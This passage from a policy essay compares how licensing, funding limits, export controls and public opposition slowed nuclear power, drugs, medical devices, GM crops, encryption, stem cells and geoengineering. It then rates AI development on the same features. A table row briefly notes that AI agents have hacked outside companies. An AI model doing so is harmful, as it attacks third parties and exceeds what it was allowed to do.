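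Nuclear power complicates the comparison, because its licensing system was much older than the rules that slowed construction. The AEC wrote Part 50 in 1956, before the first large American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, at the end of 1957. That framework has lasted 70 years. For the first decade or so it did little to slow construction, and reactors seemed to be getting cheaper. Regulators added the expensive requirements later, using powers Congress had given them in 1954. Similarly, the 1962 drug amendments built on the safety review of 1938. So an early law can last a long time without slowing anything at first, and its main effect may be to give a later regulator the authority to be strict.

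The supersonic ban shows how an early rule can outlive its original circumstances. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, because the sonic boom disturbed people below. Congress had already stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so the ban didn't end that project. Concorde, the British and French airliner that entered service in 1976, had other problems besides the ban. It burned a lot of fuel and had few seats, so it might also have lost money flying supersonic between New York and Los Angeles, had that been legal. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes and retired the last in 2003.

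The ban probably mattered more later on. It limited speed instead of noise, so a company that made the boom quieter still could not have sold a supersonic aircraft for overland routes. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California, with special permission, and reported that no boom reached the ground. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard. Boom was still developing its airliner, so supersonic passenger flights were still years away.

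### What keeps a rule in place

A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and legislatures rarely find time to do so. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that even temporary bans tend to be extended. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to end and now only has to defend the status quo. The ban has also left its opponents with less money and influence. Laws that expire automatically would weaken this effect, but they are uncommon.

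AI Impacts cites recombinant DNA as a case where a temporary ban left permanent restrictions behind. It did leave some, but the example supports the argument less well than it seems to. The 1974 letter covered only two types of experiment, although AI Impacts says it covered all of them. Most of the restrictions that followed were gone within about eight years, partly because NIH could relax its Guidelines without a vote in Congress.

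Companies can also come to depend on a rule that keeps out rivals, as large drug companies may depend on the cost of trials. This can't fully explain why rules last, because nuclear rules lasted just as long with little benefit to anyone in the industry. Utilities were competing with coal and gas, which the rules didn't keep out. Regulators also have a reason to keep rules, because they take the blame for accidents but seldom for delays.

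A rule can also shrink the group of people who would campaign against it. According to AI Impacts, new technologies depend on hype to attract investors and staff, and a ban leads both to look elsewhere. Investors may come back quickly when the ban ends, but students who chose another career will not. American nuclear power fits this account well. After utilities stopped ordering reactors, few companies had immediate use for a faster licence, and suppliers and skilled workers gradually left. Gene therapy fits it less well, because researchers kept starting trials after 1999 and investment returned once treatments began to work.

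If a rule's opponents usually get weaker over time, reversals should come when someone new has a strong reason to want one, which is roughly what happened with drug regulation.

### How drug approval became faster

In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying within a year or two of diagnosis and had no effective treatment. The FDA approved the first drug, AZT, in March 1987, less than two years after a patient first took it. Activists wanted the agency to move as fast on other drugs, and in October 1988 more than a thousand of them surrounded its headquarters in Maryland. Earlier critics of the FDA had been economists and drug companies, but these were patients who would die waiting for drugs to be approved, and reporters could interview them.

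The FDA formally created accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company win approval for a drug that treats a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV, the surrogate endpoint was at first the number of certain immune cells in the blood. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better. In 1996 the FDA took 42 days to approve indinavir, one of the drugs that turned HIV into a treatable disease.

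Accelerated approval left the 1962 law in place and kept the burden of proof on the company, but let the company supply part of the proof after sales began. The risk is that the company never supplies it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, through this route in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until 2023, after women had been taking an apparently useless drug for 12 years.

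Congress dealt with the slow reviews separately. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee with each application. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. The fees lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, which it has done each time because both the agency and the industry want them to continue.

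Tomas Philipson and three colleagues tried to weigh the benefits of faster reviews against their dangers in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. To estimate the harm, they blamed the 1992 fee system for every drug submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that nobody had benefited from those drugs. Even so, the loss came to about 56,000 years of life, or two-fifths of the lowest estimate of the gain. The gain is less certain, because reviews might have become faster without the fees. But much of the delay before 1992 evidently came from a shortage of reviewers, which a government can fix without accepting weaker evidence.

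Covid-19 vaccines were a more dramatic case, but the FDA relaxed its requirements less than many people think. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and on 11 December the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use, after a trial in about 43,000 people. The FDA had asked for proof that a vaccine worked and at least two months of follow-up in half of the participants. Most of the time was saved because governments promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, companies overlapped trial phases that they normally run in sequence, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials produced an answer within months. The emergency power dates from 2004. Using it did not change the ordinary law, and vaccines for other diseases went back to the usual route.

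### What happened when the FDA moved medical devices to lighter classes

Medical devices offer clearer evidence than drugs of how a field responds to lighter rules, because the rules for drug approval changed for many drugs at once and for reasons connected with the diseases. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices only have to be equivalent to something already on sale, and most class I devices need no review.

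In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to bring out a new type of device waited 34% longer for approval than the company that followed it, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimated that this delay added up to more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell substantially when the FDA published clear guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Small companies were also less likely to be first into a new market, perhaps because they could less easily afford the cost of waiting.

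These results help distinguish the delay caused by strict requirements from the delay caused by unclear ones. The first company has to work out with the regulator what counts as enough evidence, and its competitors benefit from the answer. A regulator could remove part of the delay from unclear requirements by writing them down, without relaxing them.

Parker Rogers tested the effect of the requirements themselves in *Regulating the Innovators*. At various times the FDA moved certain types of device from a stricter class to a lighter one, and Rogers compared them with similar types whose class did not change. After the move, companies produced more and better new devices, new firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Small and inexperienced firms responded most. General changes in science or the economy would have affected both groups, so the change in class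 is the most likely cause of the difference.

Rogers also found no measurable increase in deaths or serious injuries from faulty devices. In some cases the rate of harm fell, possibly because companies are easier to sue once they lose the protection of formal approval, and so take more care. But the FDA chose which devices to move, presumably ones it already thought safe, so the study is weak evidence that the FDA could safely relax its rules on riskier devices, though it is good evidence that the old rules had slowed the ones it moved.

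### The rewriting of American nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators began their own reversal in 2019, about four decades after the industry's orders had dried up. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, Congress told the NRC to create a licensing process suited to new kinds of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further by reducing licensing fees and offering prizes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) recounts. The timing owes a lot to electricity demand, which was growing again because of data centres and electric cars.

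President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to revise all of its regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* blames an overly risk-averse culture for the lack of new reactors. The order requires a decision on each new reactor within 18 months, whereas approvals had previously taken several years. It also gave the agency nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to finish them, by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

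The NRC finished one large piece, Part 53, in March 2026. The older Part 50 assumes that ordinary water cools the reactor, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 covers every type of reactor and lets developers use a risk analysis to show that a design is safe. The NRC (2026) calls it the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956. The agency issued it almost two years before Congress's deadline, but seven years after the 2019 Act. Part 53 is voluntary, and developers can still use the old rules.

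Several more rules followed in the autumn:

- On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule on reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. Developers can now use that evidence in an application for a commercial licence. They still have to show how it meets NRC requirements and account for any changes to the design.
- On 3 November it published new procedures for contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application. Earlier hearings often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A hearing can now begin before the staff finish their technical review. The NRC expects most to take 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest under six, the National Law Review reports.
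- On 17 November it published a rule that limits its independent committee of reactor safety experts to the reviews that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) notes that the change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

These rules met the deadline, at least for publication, but many others were not due until later. In March officials had said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed final dates after 23 November for 15 of the 28 rules under the order, including those that matter most to builders. The NRC planned to finish its rule for microreactors, very small reactors that can be built in a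 factory, in January 2027, and its radiation rule and main revision of reactor licensing in February. It had proposed the licensing revision only in July, nearly five months after the order's deadline for proposals. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as expecting some final rules "deeper into next calendar year".

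So even under direct orders from a president who wanted speed, an agency needed more than 18 months to undo its own rules. Deregulation requires the same proposals and public comment as regulation, and the comments can change the result. After objections, for example, the NRC dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations at hearings.

The NRC has also tried to make some regulations expire automatically by attaching conditional expiry dates to them. Some will lapse in January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis. The NRC (2026) lists among the regulations with these dates the aircraft impact requirement, which made Westinghouse redesign the AP1000's containment building in 2009.

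### The safety concerns

The proposed radiation rule would abolish the ALARA principle but keep the existing limits on doses to workers and the public. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) explains that ALARA worked with those limits by keeping exposure well below them. Operators would instead have to take stronger precautions as doses approach a limit. Nieh argues that this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. ALARA is ambiguous, but a company with no duty to go below the limit has less reason to do so. Whether doses rise will depend on how demanding the new precautions are. Part 53 already omits the term (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

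Other critics worry about who will check the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected that the October rule could let developers bypass civilian oversight, because some of the military evidence may be secret. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC added wording confirming that its safety standards had not changed. It also reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House had proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

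The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the executive orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now send its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that the agency still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. The staff losses are the more immediate problem, because a smaller and less experienced staff can meet a fixed deadline only by working faster or checking less. If an accident followed, licensing could eventually slow too.

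### Has construction followed?

By November 2026 the new rules had produced permits but few large reactors. The NRC had issued a construction permit to TerraPower for an advanced reactor in Wyoming and allowed the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to restart. On 9 November the chemical company Dow announced a permit for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas. It was the first for that type of reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

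Dow has not decided whether to build the reactors. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* says that Dow's board will consider a preliminary decision in 2027 and that the plant could start in the early 2030s. Dow will also need a separate operating licence, as utilities did in the 1960s. The reactors would produce 320 megawatts in total. The administration wants to add about 300 gigawatts by 2050, almost a thousand times as much. Shortages of suppliers and trained workers may slow Dow's project even if it receives every permit.

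Small test reactors have moved much faster. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new microreactor designs that sustained a nuclear chain reaction in 2026. Private companies built five of them under authorisations from the Department of Energy, without an NRC licence. Aalo Atomics reached that point about ten months after breaking ground. The contrast suggests that the NRC's process had been a real obstacle to testing. But these were brief physics experiments, and the first company to succeed has already dismantled its reactor to make room for the next version. Nobody has yet shown that a microreactor can run for years or supply electricity at a competitive price.

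Cheap natural gas could still undo the reforms. About a dozen licensed American reactors closed in the years before the order because they could not compete with gas, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, yet his company closed a working reactor at Three Mile Island for economic reasons.

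### Whether fields catch up

Progress might speed up after a restraint ends, because the technology's inputs kept improving in the meantime. If the field then caught up completely, even a long restraint would have little lasting effect. AI Impacts looked for this pattern, often called overhang, because some people fear that a pause in AI development would end in a sudden jump. It checked several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of technical progress, for steady progress followed by a pause with an outside cause and then rapid growth back to the old trend.

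It found no clear example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a driver first broke the record in a jet-powered car. Aircraft makers had developed jet engines during the pause. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but even this burst fell short of the earlier trend. Optical cables matched the expected shape better, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three improvements at once.

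This failure to find overhang is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few technologies have faced a strict outside restraint that was later removed completely, so there were few chances to see catch-up. Alcohol is one example, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933. But nobody has comparable figures for the cost of making it before and after the ban, and a fall in drinking after Prohibition doesn't show whether brewing had improved.

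AI Impacts also suggests that inputs may not keep improving at the same rate during a pause. Builders of racing cars buy hardly any jet engines, so a halt in record attempts made no difference to engine makers. But if an input is used mainly in the restrained technology, the input's makers lose sales and have less reason to invest.

Drug approvals rose briefly after 1992 for a different reason. The extra reviewers were mostly clearing a backlog of drugs that companies had already developed and submitted. The FDA approved 53 new drugs in 1996, roughly twice as many as in a typical year earlier in the decade, but the number was back to 27 by 2000. American nuclear power had no similar backlog of applications in 2025.

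## What distinguished the rules that slowed a technology from those that did not?

American nuclear licensing and the 1962 drug amendments slowed their fields a great deal, while the rules on recombinant DNA and gene therapy delayed theirs by about two years at most. These four cases are too similar to explain the difference by themselves, since all are American and in each an authority could stop work before it began. Four other cases vary more in who imposed the restraint and how.

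### Four contrast cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long classed it as a munition, so companies needed a licence for each sale abroad. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the government failed to gain control of research and relied on export rules instead. In 1992 the government agreed to approve software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the government's own 56-bit standard was about 65,000 times harder to break.

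Strong encryption spread anyway. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email program called PGP with much longer keys, and a grand jury investigated him for over a year before dropping the case. MIT's press printed the program's source code as a book, which the government did not challenge. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that by 1999 foreign companies were selling 805 encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A group that opposed the controls helped pay for that survey. Some of the same researchers had counted 656 products in December 1997. Industry groups and privacy advocates campaigned together against the rules (New America, *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*), and the government relaxed them in January 2000, though companies still had to submit products for review before selling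 them (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

Export controls on encryption affected how many people used it more than who could get it. Diffie and Landau think the controls reduced its use even inside the United States, where it was legal. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so it sold the weaker version at home too. Diffie helped invent modern cryptography and opposed the controls, so he was not neutral. But he and Landau concede that domestic customers did not want security enough to pay for a separate version. Most web pages loaded without encryption until about 2016, so weak demand and technical difficulty probably mattered more than the export controls.

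Europe held back genetically modified (GM) crops for much longer. Most of these crops carry added genes that let them survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize called MON810 in 1998, but then approvals stopped. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this halt, which no law imposed, as a political decision to wait for stricter rules. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both held up the applications. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel found in 2006 that the halt had lasted from June 1999 until at least August 2003 and that Europe had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting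 the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

Winning the case did not get the crops into European fields. MON810 is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU. They grew 70,317 hectares of it in 2024, nearly all in Spain, according to the French food safety agency ANSES. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* puts the world total at a record 216 million hectares in 2025, including 70 million in Brazil. The EU's share is about 0.03%. The rules also affected research. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, finds that Spanish companies and institutes run very few field trials because they have little hope of selling the results.

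Lighter rules would not have closed the whole gap. MON810 protects maize from an insect called the corn borer, and Spanish farmers plant it mainly where that insect is common. Europe also imports large amounts of GM soybeans for animal feed, so its livestock farmers benefit from GM crops grown elsewhere.

The EU has loosened its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which its highest court had placed under the existing GM law in 2018. The European Parliament adopted a new law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. Plants with only small changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't qualify, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, which excludes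 the traits behind most GM crops in the Americas. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can ban farmers from growing them. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change in this field for three decades. It applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, 30 years after the approval of MON810.

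The United States limited embryonic stem cell research only by restricting federal funding. These cells can become any type of cell in the body, but researchers had to destroy a human embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money to cell lines that already existed, of which only about 20 proved usable. Scientists could still use other money, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for the field. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared how often American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries. It found that American output fell 35–40% short of the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, thanks to researchers at leading universities and those with partners abroad. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. By then scientists in Japan and the United States had learned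 to turn ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which made embryos less important.

Opponents of solar geoengineering have stopped experiments without any ban. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, after protests from environmental groups and a dispute over a patent. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a Harvard team's flight, which would only have tested equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the council that represents the Indigenous Saami. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering, because warming is not yet very costly and the particles would work within months or years. The lack of research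 is harder to explain. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition prevents the experiments that could show this.

### Two attempts to generalise

AI Impacts drew general lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier. But researchers didn't run the first one for Covid-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

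Social norms matter most in this account, because they make people obey rules that would be profitable to break. If Pfizer had infected volunteers without permission, it would have risked a fine, but doctors would also have shunned it, and it might not have survived. Norms differ between countries, which is one reason France built many reactors and Italy closed its own.

Scientists have the most influence over these norms while a field is young, since politicians and the public look to them to judge what is acceptable. At that stage, a few respected people can change a field's direction. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking a taboo on geoengineering research, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. It also suggests that accidents shape opinion for decades, and that limits on deployment slow development, as they may have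 done with nuclear power.

The article acknowledges that it states its claims more confidently than the evidence justifies, and it leaves open whether famous accidents changed people's minds or only gave existing opponents a good example. The biggest doubt is about who would have gained from going ahead. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but no company could collect the benefit of a cooler planet. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. If nobody stood to profit much, these cases are not evidence that people can resist a strong temptation.

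Maas's *Paths Untaken* covers a much wider range of cases. Some of the technologies came late. For example, English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people abandoned projects they had considered or begun, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. States pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

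In Maas's view, governments and companies find it easier to give up a technology on their own when the work is long, the payoff uncertain and the intermediate steps unprofitable. It also helps if one institution controls the whole project or the public dislikes it. He warns that motives are hard to recover, because people looking back tend to assume that an abandoned technology never worked, even where officials had worried about its risks or about a treaty. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit restraint when a technology was dropped for practical reasons. His list includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off copper needles in orbit. The United States launched hundreds of millions of needles in 1963, and communications satellites then made them unnecessary.

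Maas describes his research as unfinished and says many of the cases need further study. He concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint, and he doesn't claim that restraint would be easy or wise.

### Ten features and ten cases

The table compares ten cases on features that might help a restraint slow a technology, and on one, foreign rivals, that might weaken it. It adds two earlier examples to the four main cases and the four contrast cases: the American ban on supersonic flight over land, and French nuclear licensing, which resembled the American system in several ways but did much less to slow construction. Y means that a case had the feature, P that it partly did, and N that it didn't.

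| Case | Permission needed first | Developer must prove safety | Visible and costly | Few developers | Funding controlled | Remembered accident | Close substitute | Weak strategic demand | Value hard to capture | Rivals abroad free to proceed | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | Y | Y | Y | P | N | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Large in the US |
| US drug approval | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y | P | Y | N | P | Large in the 1960s |
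| European GM crop approvals | Y | Y | P | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Very large in Europe |
| Opposition to solar geoengineering | P | P | P | Y | P | N | P | Y | Y | Y | Very large for outdoor tests |
| US supersonic ban | Y | P | Y | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | P | Uncertain, probably larger later |
| Recombinant DNA rules | P | P | N | Y | Y | N | N | P | N | P | Two years at most |
| Gene therapy rules | Y | Y | Y | N | P | Y | P | Y | N | Y | A year or two |
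| US stem cell funding limits | N | N | P | P | P | N | P | Y | N | Y | Temporary, mainly in the US |
| US encryption export controls | Y | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | Y | Delayed use, not availability |
| French nuclear licensing | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | N | N | N | Y | Small |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. For example, France is marked as lacking a substitute because it had little oil, gas or cheap coal of its own, although it could have imported more coal.

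When a technology needs permission, officials can stop it by doing nothing, as they did with European GM crops. But they can approve it quickly too, as French officials did when licensing reactors. A technology can also be stopped without a legal requirement for permission. British and Swedish law didn't ban the geoengineering tests, but the teams depended on universities, funders and a launch site, any of which could back out.

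Rules that require permission usually also put the burden of proof on the developer, but American drug law once separated the two. From 1938 to 1962 companies had to submit new drugs for review, but could sell them unless the FDA acted to stop them. Congress shifted the burden to companies in the same law that required proof of efficacy, so the shift explains only part of the slowdown that followed. Gene therapy suggests that this burden does not slow a technology much by itself, since its developers also had to prove their case and the rules delayed them by only a year or two.

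Visible, expensive work is easier to control. Nobody can build a commercial reactor in secret, whereas anyone with a computer could copy the encryption program PGP. But scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments even though the work needed only an ordinary laboratory, because publishing the results would have exposed anyone who broke it.

The small size of the field also helped the moratorium. But rules can slow a large industry with many competing companies too, as the 1962 amendments did. Having few developers can even speed a technology up, as it did in France, where a single utility built standard reactors.

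Control of funding gave NIH strong influence over recombinant DNA research, but federal funding limits had much less effect on stem cell research. In 2001 many scientists, patients and state governments thought those limits were wrong, and some of them could pay for the research themselves. A funding condition is therefore weak when other funders reject the reason for it.

Accidents seem to affect whether a rule appears more than how much it slows a field. A disaster can give politicians the votes for a law they already wanted, as thalidomide did in 1962. But Europeans held back GM crops for decades, although no GM food is known to have caused a comparable disaster. Mad cow disease, which British officials linked to human deaths in 1996, was unrelated to genetic modification, but it had damaged trust in food regulators and may have had the same effect as a GM accident. In gene therapy, a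 death in a trial did not hold the field back for long.

People give up less when a rule slows a technology that has a close substitute. Americans could burn coal and gas instead of building reactors, and European farmers could plant ordinary maize. A substitute also makes the rule's effect harder to measure, because customers might have preferred it anyway. Drug approval is the best counterexample, because patients often had no alternative. The 1962 law slowed medicines for untreatable diseases as well as treatable ones. But protests by patients with untreatable diseases led the FDA to create faster routes to approval in the 1980s and 1990s, so the lack of a substitute did eventually weaken the rule.

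Military or strategic demand can override a restraint or keep the technology outside it. The American supersonic ban applied only to civil aircraft, and air forces went on flying faster than sound. France built reactors quickly after 1973 because its government wanted to depend less on imported oil. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are strong evidence that restraint can hold despite such demand, since few technologies have more military value. Some states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had wanted the bomb but gave up their programmes under American pressure, with American protection as a partial substitute.

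Private profit gives companies a reason to fight a rule, but it doesn't ensure that they win. Geoengineering is the clearest case of a technology whose value no single firm could capture. Because no company expected a large profit, opponents faced little organised resistance. Seed companies, by contrast, hold patents on GM crops and earn money from every bag they sell, yet they still lost almost the whole European market for GM seed.

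Foreign competition helped to end the American encryption controls. According to a 1998 advisory report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, the German company Brokat broke into internet banking because it offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and it came to hold half of the European market. But Europe kept its limits on GM crops even though farmers in the Americas planted them on a vast scale.

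Whether a rule slowed a technology depended partly on whom it bound. Export controls restrict a country's own companies and leave foreign competitors free to take their customers. Rules on what people may sell or grow in a country apply to foreign companies too. German and American drug companies both had to satisfy the FDA before selling in the United States, so the 1962 law gave foreign companies no advantage in the American market. But companies can avoid a country's limits on production by making goods elsewhere and importing them, unless the country restricts those imports as well.

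### Necessary and merely helpful features

Two conditions are almost necessary for a rule to slow a technology substantially. The first is that someone can withhold something developers can't easily get elsewhere, such as a licence, a grant, a launch site or the good opinion of colleagues. This is almost true by definition, but it explains why the encryption controls and the stem cell limits achieved so little. Customers could buy encryption from foreign companies, and scientists could find other funders.

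The other condition is that no powerful government or organisation wants the technology badly enough to override the restraint. Strategic demand was weak in all five cases at the top of the table. The abandoned weapons programmes were exceptions, but abandoning them usually took security guarantees, outside pressure or both.

Meeting both conditions isn't sufficient. Regulators could stop any gene therapy trial, and no army was pressing for the treatments, but the field still recovered once its vectors improved. The burden of proof, visible work, a small number of developers and a close substitute each make a large effect more likely, but none is essential. Accidents help to create rules, and opposition to rules is weaker when a technology's value is hard to capture. Foreign rivals have more influence on whether a rule slows a technology worldwide than on whether it slows it at home. American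 nuclear licensing and European GM rules both had large domestic effects while other countries went ahead.

The list omits whether developers can meet a clear standard and then proceed, which may matter as much as any feature it includes. French utilities could repeat an approved design, while American utilities had to meet requirements that kept changing. Molecular biologists got their rules relaxed when the evidence improved. A geoengineering team has no agreed test it could pass to satisfy its opponents.

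### What ten cases can prove

Ten features that are each present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of those combinations. With so few cases, a feature can easily appear important by chance. A feature assigned to each case by coin toss would match the outcome in at least eight of the ten cases 5.5% of the time. With ten such features, the chance that at least one would match that well is 43%.

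The evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes. The cases are not independent, since the RAC began with recombinant DNA and later reviewed gene therapy, which also came under the drug laws. The outcomes aren't directly comparable either, because the stem cell limits reduced the number of papers, European rules kept crops out of fields, and opponents of geoengineering stopped experiments. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which technologies stalled, which makes it tempting to mark a substitute as close in those cases. The six added cases are as hand-picked as the four main ones.

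Comparisons within one technology are more reliable than the table because they hold more of the other features constant. The United States and France built similar reactors under different licensing systems, and farmers in Spain and Brazil could choose from very different lists of GM crops. Such comparisons suggest that rules can have large effects within a country. They are much weaker evidence about a worldwide slowdown, because there is no other world with different rules to compare with ours, and because geoengineering is the only one of the ten cases in which restraint in a few countries coincided with almost no outdoor work anywhere.

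## Which of these features does AI development share?

AI developers in late 2026 depend on advanced chips and large data centres, which few companies can supply. A government could therefore withhold something developers need, as regulators did with reactor licences. But restraint has rarely lasted when a powerful government strongly wanted the technology, and the governments best placed to restrain AI also see it as a strategic asset.

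The table rates AI on ten features that help explain why some restraints slowed a technology more than others did. Y means AI has the feature, P means it partly does, and N means it doesn't.

| Feature | AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed first | N | American companies need no licence to train or use a model |
| Developer must prove safety | N | No general American law demands proof |
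| Visible and costly | P | Outsiders can see the data centres but not the work inside |
| Few developers | Y | A handful of companies train the strongest models |
| Funding controlled | N | Private companies and investors pay |
| Remembered accident | P | AI agents have hacked outside companies, but there has been no disaster like thalidomide |
| Close substitute | P | People could keep using existing models, or do the work themselves |
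| Weak strategic demand | N | The United States and China compete for the lead |
| Value hard to capture | N | Developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Rivals abroad free to proceed | Y | Chinese companies train strong models too |

The entries on permission and proof describe current law, which a legislature can change. If the United States required a licence and proof of safety for large models, AI would match French nuclear licensing on seven of the ten features, and European approvals of GM crops on seven as well. French licensing hardly slowed construction, while the European rules kept almost all GM crops out of the fields, so we can't predict what a licence would do to AI by counting shared features. One difference is that France wanted reactors for strategic reasons, whereas no European government wanted GM maize as much, and AI resembles the French case in this respect.

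### Chips, data centres and a few companies

Developers train AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the strongest models need whole campuses of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds these sites with satellite images and permit records, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW. A site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI had 824 MW, slightly more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average.

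Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. This uncertainty matters little to a regulator who only wants to know where the big sites are.

The owners are easy to list too. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. China is far behind on this measure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, at about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

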